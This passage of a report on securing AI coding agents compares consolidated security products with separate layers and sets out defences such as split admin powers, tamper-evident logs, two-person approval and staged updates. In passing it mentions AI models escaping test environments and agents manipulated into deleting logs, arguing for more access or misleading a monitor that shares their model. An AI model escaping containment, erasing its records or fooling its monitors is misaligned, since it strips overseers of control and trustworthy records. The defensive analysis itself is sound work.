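These six cases illustrate how failures happen, but we can't tell from them which kind is more common, because companies and researchers report some failures more than others. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that cloud providers don't always disclose flaws in their own systems when customers don't need to act. Many failures at the joins inside integrated products may be flaws of this kind. A failure at a join between different companies' tools is harder to keep quiet, because several companies know about it and each may have to notify its own customers.

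Suppose 100 failures happen at joins between companies and 100 inside integrated products. If the public hears about 60 of the first group and 20 of the second, joins will seem three times as dangerous as integrated products, although both had the same number of failures.

There is also an opposite bias, because researchers prefer to examine products with millions of users, where a discovery brings attention and sometimes a reward. Microsoft, for example, rewarded Silverfort for its discovery. Hardly anyone outside a company will examine the script its engineer wrote to connect three security tools. If that script fails, the company may fix it without telling anyone, or never notice.

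Commercial interests also affect which cases researchers publish and what they recommend. Unit 42's article on AgentCore ends with a list of Palo Alto Networks products for finding agents with excessive permissions, and Silverfort's ends with an offer to demonstrate its identity platform. Okta concludes from the Drift thefts that companies need a "unified identity security fabric", which roughly describes what Okta sells. A supplier of separate monitoring tools could have cited the same thefts to recommend separate tools.

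The technical findings are more reliable than the recommendations. Microsoft confirmed Silverfort's discovery and changed its product, and Amazon agreed that the default role was too broad. Okta's account of its own defenses has less outside support, though its chief security officer gave CyberScoop the same explanation.

First accounts also tend to be incomplete. Google described the Drift thefts as a problem with the Salesforce connection, then warned two days later that other connections were also affected. Microsoft published a probable explanation for the theft of its key in September 2023, realized soon afterwards that part of it was wrong, but didn't correct it until March 2024. Anthropic changed its assessment of its models after about two months. Stryker initially reported no malicious software, but its investigators later found a file the attackers had used to hide their activity.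 Anyone who classified these incidents by cause in the first week would have had to reclassify several.

### The missing denominator

The large annual breach reports don't give a more representative answer, because they don't sort breaches by whether they started at a join between tools or inside an integrated product. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* tracks how often a third party was involved. That category can include both a token stolen from a small add-on supplier and a flaw in a large integrated product, so a rise in it supports neither side. Mandiant's *M-Trends* sorts the intrusions the company investigates by how the attackers first got in, so a stolen password goes into the same category whether it opened one tool or every tool the victim had.

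Google's count of previously unknown flaws that attackers have used includes flaws in security and networking products, which is useful evidence that attackers target security tools. But a firewall flaw counts once, whether customers bought the firewall alone or as part of a suite, and the count doesn't show how many protections failed along with the firewall.

Comparing the two approaches requires knowing how many companies use each one and how many of those suffer a breach. Nobody publishes such breach rates for comparable organizations, and breach counts alone can mislead badly. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies suffer a breach in a year, and that 60 of the 100 had consolidated their security tools. We couldn't tell whether consolidated companies were breached more often without knowing how many of the 1,000 had consolidated.

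| How many of the 1,000 companies had consolidated | Breach rate, consolidated | Breach rate, separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 8% | 16% |
| 600 | 10% | 10% |
| 400 | 15% | 6.7% |

The same 60 breaches could mean that consolidation halves the risk, has no effect on it or more than doubles it. BCG's survey found that most security chiefs had consolidated their suppliers in most product categories, so we should expect a long list of breaches at consolidated companies even if consolidation works well.

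The companies would also have to be comparable. Large firms attract more attackers, and a firm that has just suffered a breach may consolidate in response. A study that recorded only the firm's current tools would then attribute a failure of separate layers to the integrated product. Researchers would need to record what each company used before the breach, along with its size, industry and number of security staff. They would also need a definition of "consolidated" that distinguishes one shared system from several products bought from one vendor.

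Cyber insurers are probably best placed to study this, since they can ask customers which tools they use and later see who makes a claim. The study would have to be large. If 10% of companies with separate layers and 8% of those with an integrated product suffered a breach each year, researchers would need about 3,200 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a year.

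Even that study would poorly measure the danger that most worries supporters of separate layers, a supplier compromise that reaches every customer. Suppose all 3,200 consolidated companies used the same product, and its supplier had a 2% chance per year of such a compromise. A one-year study would have a 98% chance of recording no breaches of this kind and a 2% chance of recording 3,200 at once. Over ten years, the chance of recording none would still be about 82%. The companies would provide plenty of evidence about ordinary mistakes and stolen passwords, but for supplier compromise they would count as a single observation because they all share one supplier.

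## Can one product keep its parts separate?

Many buyers want tools that share one record of what an agent is doing, but they don't want one attacker to be able to defeat every protection. The intermediate position is that a company can mostly get both if its tools share data and an interface but divide the powers that would be disastrous to lose together. For the software company with the coding agent, these are the powers to grant access, loosen the sandbox and erase the logs.

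Martin Riley, chief technology officer of the consultancy Bridewell, takes roughly this view in Computer Weekly's *Strong security balances consolidation and best-of-breed capabilities*. He favors consolidation because tools with a common data model can reveal attack patterns that alerts pieced together from separate tools miss. But he advises customers to keep independent logging and alerting that would survive a failure of the platform, and enough skilled staff to work by hand if the automation disappears. He also wants them to be able to export their detection rules so they can leave the platform. He doesn't think this requires duplicating every tool.

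Supporters of full integration can object that each division brings back a connection that somebody has to maintain. If the company keeps a copy of its logs outside the product, for example, the connection to that copy can fail unnoticed, just as a connection between two suppliers' tools can. A team of three may also have too few people to assign each power to a different person.

Supporters of separate layers can object that the divisions inside one product may not be real, because the supplier sets them and customers usually can't inspect them. The separation between three administrator roles in one console, for example, depends on the console's code. In 2023 Microsoft had separate signing keys for consumer and business accounts, but its mail service accepted either kind.

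### What official guidance asks for

Government advice on AI agents recommends some central control and some independence. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with CISA, the NSA and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends one central service that checks identity and permission for every request. It warns that if a system checks permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. It also recommends overlapping layers of security controls and "multiple independent monitoring systems" that check agents' reports against the logs. It makes no recommendation on whether to buy these from one supplier or several.

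Its advice on logs is mainly about agents. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a human should approve any request to delete log entries. This would stop a manipulated coding agent from altering or deleting the record of its actions, but it would not stop a dishonest administrator, who may be the person approving deletions.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST with NSA and CISA, followed in October, after several AI developers' models had escaped from test environments. The ten practices are voluntary and mostly for organizations that train or test powerful agents, though they may also apply to companies that use such agents. They include giving agents the least access they need, limiting network connections to a strict list where possible, and building ways to stop an agent quickly. Under the practices, engineers should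 also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the October document also cautions against relying only on AI to monitor AI. The president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had told Congress that leading developers now do almost exactly that because there is too much data for people to read.

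NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a demonstration project and asked the public how companies should revoke an agent's keys and make its logs tamper-proof. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since published blog posts on the subject, most recently Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The project's planned practice guide would offer examples rather than requirements.

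### Separate accounts and signing keys

The simplest way to separate the parts is to give the identity tool, the sandbox and monitoring different administrator accounts. An attacker who steals the sandbox account can let the coding agent connect to an outside server, but can't issue the agent a token with more permissions or delete its log entries.

This protection fails if a higher account can reassign the roles, so a buyer should ask whether the product has such an account. If it does, the buyer can reserve the account for emergencies, require two people to unlock it, and set an alarm to go off whenever it is used.

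Signing keys also need to be separate. If the same key signs the coding agent's tokens and the sandbox's policies, anyone who steals it can forge both. With separate keys, someone who steals one can forge only what that key signs, provided that the sandbox rejects policies signed with the token key, a kind of check that Microsoft's mail service lacked.

More keys mean more replacements to schedule, and an expired key can stop work. Staffing is a bigger problem for a small team. If three employees each run one function, a function has no administrator when its owner is ill. Giving another employee a backup account solves this but weakens the separation, because that person can then administer two functions. Separate accounts and keys also don't limit a supplier that can update all three functions.

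### A log that administrators can't alter

To protect the log from the product's administrators, the company can copy each entry to storage in another account as soon as the product creates it. The storage accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. An intruder who takes over the product an hour later can't erase the record of how they got in.

A hash chain makes tampering visible. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and any change to the data changes the fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

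hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If an administrator alters entry 500 in a log of 10,000 entries, fingerprint 500 and the 9,500 after it no longer match. She can recalculate them all, but the last one will differ from any copy saved where she can't change it. If nobody saved such a copy, the chain offers no protection against her.

Neither method helps if the entries are false to begin with. A compromised product could record one harmless download while the agent copies the whole folder, or it could stop sending entries. The company needs an alert for when entries stop arriving. It also needs a second record that the product doesn't control, such as the storage service's own access log, which would show 10,000 downloads even if the product recorded only one.

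The copy costs money to store and creates another place where secrets can leak, since logs often contain them. It also needs its own alerts, because without them it will only help investigators after an attack.

### Approval by two people

Some actions affect every agent or machine at once, such as wiping devices or lifting all sandbox limits. The product can require a second administrator to approve them. Suppose a company has five administrators, each with an independent 2% chance per year of losing control of their account. The chance that an attacker gets at least one account is 9.6%, but the chance of getting two or more in the same year is

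1 − 0.98⁵ − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ = 0.4%

Requiring two approvals loses its benefit if one stolen account can create another. In the Stryker attack, the intruders reportedly created new administrator accounts before wiping devices. Creating an administrator and switching off the approval rule should therefore also need two approvals.

If the rule applies only to actions on ten or more machines, an attacker can avoid it by wiping nine at a time. A daily limit on the total number of machines wiped prevents this.

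Second approvers can become careless. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests from agents start clicking "allow" without thinking. The same could happen to an administrator who approves 40 changes a day. The company should require a second approver only for rare and dangerous actions, and let one person halt an agent. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reported on December 3 that CISA wants tighter access controls and advance authorization. If a company decides beforehand who may shut down what, that would help it avoid looking for a second signature during an attack.

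### Staged updates

A supplier that stages its updates sends each one to a few machines first, watches for trouble, and then sends it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of the machines first and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, assuming it noticed the problem as quickly as it actually did.

Staging is much less effective against malicious updates, because attackers can make them behave normally during the trial. The compromised SolarWinds updates went undetected for months, longer than any supplier would wait between stages.

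Rollback returns a machine to the previous version, but it can't recover a stolen credential, and a machine that crashes on startup may be unable to receive the instruction to roll back. An attacker who can order a rollback can also reinstall an old version with a known flaw, so the product should refuse versions below a set minimum.

The main drawback is delay. While an urgent detection rule is released in stages, the machines that receive it last remain exposed to the attack it detects. A supplier can shorten the delay by releasing detection rules over hours and program code over days. The software company can add a stage of its own by updating one sandbox, running a few actions that it should block, and then updating the others.

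### Security products outside the Windows kernel

In June 2025 Microsoft announced a private preview of Windows features that let antivirus and similar products run outside the kernel. Part of CrowdStrike's sensor ran inside the kernel. If a product running outside it has a fault like CrowdStrike's, the product stops but Windows and the other protections on the machine keep running. Microsoft also began requiring suppliers in its antivirus partner program to release updates gradually.

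Moving a product out of the kernel limits the damage from a crash more than the damage from a compromise. A monitoring tool that can still read every file and halt any program is useful to an attacker even outside the kernel. An intruder with administrator rights may also be able to switch the product off more easily there, unless Windows protects it.

Competition is also a concern, because suppliers whose products run outside the kernel depend on the access Microsoft gives them, and Microsoft sells a rival product. If it gave its own product better access, customers would have a reason to consolidate with Microsoft unrelated to the quality of its tools.

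### When a part goes down

If monitoring crashes and the computer keeps running, the product must either block the agent's actions (failing closed) or allow them unwatched (failing open). Customers should choose before an outage, because the supplier's default may not suit them.

Failing closed is safer but causes more downtime. Suppose the identity tool, the sandbox's policy service and monitoring are each down for 0.1% of the year, at unrelated times. An agent that needs only one of them loses about 9 hours a year, while an agent that stops whenever any of them is down loses about 26. Failing open avoids the extra downtime, but an attacker who can crash monitoring can then act unobserved.

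The best choice depends on the action. If monitoring goes down, the coding agent could keep running tests on local files but lose the ability to publish code or fetch new credentials. This fits the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who want agents to stop and ask a human in uncertain situations, but also systems that keep working partially when some functions fail. Someone has to decide which actions the agent can still take without monitoring, and update that list whenever the agent gets a new tool.

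### Checks outside the agent

OpenShell enforces policy from outside the agent's process so that a manipulated agent can't override it. Security executives interviewed for *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) say businesses can't assume an AI provider's built-in safeguards will meet their needs.

An outside check still allows anything the policy permits, including a harmful edit to a file the agent is allowed to change. The checking component also becomes a more valuable target. Strict policies block some legitimate work, so somebody has to handle exceptions. According to NVIDIA, an agent in OpenShell that hits a limit can propose a policy change for a person to approve. This saves time, but it also lets a manipulated agent argue for more access.

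At least one check should also work differently from the others, because tests on agent actions suggest that rules and models miss largely different attacks. If the monitor is a language model, the sandbox's fixed list of addresses serves as that check. The list has to be maintained and sometimes blocks a legitimate address. Two mechanisms also don't protect against a faulty update if both come from the same supplier.

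### Open standards between separate products

Companies that already have separate tools can instead reduce the gaps between them. Three open standards each address a common problem: logs that don't match, names that don't match, and slow revocation.

OpenTelemetry defines a common format for logs and other records, and a way to pass a tracking number from one program to the next. If the coding agent downloads a file and then uploads it elsewhere, the log entries for both actions can carry the same number, so an analyst can see that they are linked. The link is lost if a tool drops the number. The standard doesn't determine what each tool should record or prevent anyone from altering the records afterwards.

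SPIFFE gives each running program a name and a short-lived credential that proves the name is its own. All three tools can then identify the coding agent as "test-repair" instead of using a container number in one place and a cloud role in another. SPIFFE establishes who the agent is but not what it may do. It also creates a trust root, because the tools now trust the server that issues the names. Someone who takes over that server can impersonate any agent to all three tools.

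The Shared Signals Framework lets one system send signed security notices to another, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines specific notices, such as one that a session has ended. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains both, approved the final versions in September 2025. In the example of a credential revoked at noon, the storage service could reject a copied token within moments instead of accepting it until 1:00. This works only if the service subscribes to the notices and acts on them, which the standard can't ensure.

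Someone who stole the key that signs these notices could end everyone's sessions, but couldn't gain access with a false "session ended" notice. The profile covers sessions, credentials and devices, so the company would still need its own connection to halt a running script.

Revoking tokens quickly can also tempt a company to let them last longer. Microsoft's own version, used in its cloud services, allows tokens to last up to 28 hours because the services should receive a notice if anything changes. Microsoft warns that notices can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. If they stopped arriving, a stolen token could work for up to 28 hours, compared with about an hour for an ordinary token.

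No reliable figures show how many companies use these standards in 2026. OpenTelemetry seems the best established of the three, and AWS's AgentCore produces records in its format. NIST names SPIFFE as a starting point for companies that need to identify agents, and Booth and colleagues call it "one way" to do so in their February paper. Neither document mentions Shared Signals. Booth and colleagues instead suggest revoking agents' identities across systems with SCIM, an older standard for creating and deleting accounts. Buyers should therefore test revocation between their own products before relying on it.

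### A dependency table for the coding agent

A company can find its single points of compromise by listing what each function depends on. In this invented example, the software company buys everything from Supplier A, and an employee called Maria manages all of it.

| Dependency | Identity tool | Sandbox | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A | A | A |
| Codebase | A's platform | A's platform | A's platform |
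| Control plane | A's console | A's console | A's console |
| Signing key | Key 1 | Key 1 | Key 1 |
| Administrator | Maria | Maria | Maria |
| Model | None | None | Model X |
| Cloud host | Account 1 | Account 1 | Account 1 |

An entry that appears more than once in a row of the table may be a single point of compromise, depending on what someone who took it over could do in each column. Maria's account is one because it can grant the coding agent access to every file, open the sandbox and delete the logs. Supplier A is another because it can send an update to all three functions. Six of the seven rows have the same entry in every column.

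A repeated entry isn't always this dangerous. If a flaw in the shared codebase can only crash the console, the codebase is a single point of failure rather than a single point of compromise.

The model row has no repeated entry because monitoring is the only layer that uses a model. But the coding agent runs on the same model, Model X, so an instruction that misleads the agent may also mislead its monitor.

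Now suppose the company keeps Supplier A but divides the powers among its three security staff, Maria, Ben and Chen, and copies the logs to storage that A can't alter.

| Dependency | Identity tool | Sandbox | Monitoring | Copy of the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A | A | A | Cloud provider |
| Codebase | A's platform | A's platform | A's platform | Cloud storage |
| Control plane | A's console | A's console | A's console | Storage console |
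| Signing key | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
| Administrator | Maria | Ben | Chen | Chen |
| Model | None | None | Model Y | None |
| Cloud host | Account 1 | Account 1 | Account 1 | Account 2 |

A thief with Maria's account or Key 1 can now issue tokens but can't open the sandbox or erase the logs. Chen appears twice, and someone who takes over his account could silence monitoring. But the storage blocks deletions, so the copied entries would survive, and Chen can't control the identity tool or the sandbox.

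Supplier A, its platform and its console still appear in all three main columns. Whoever controls A's updates can still disable every protection, but cannot erase what the copy has already recorded. Staged updates reduce the danger from A's mistakes, and a two-person rule for changing roles reduces the danger from a stolen account. Even with both, the company depends on A for all three functions unless it gets at least one elsewhere. Monitoring is probably the easiest to move, and a small team could begin with a simple alert on the storage service's own access log.

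Account 1 also still hosts all three functions. Account 2 helps only if nobody can control both accounts, so the company should check whether a master account for its whole cloud contract can close Account 2 and delete the copy.

The administrator row can also be misleading, because Maria, Ben and Chen may all log in through the same identity provider. Anyone who took over that provider could then give both approvals for an action that needs two. The company should add a row for how administrators log in, and make the login for the log storage independent of that provider.
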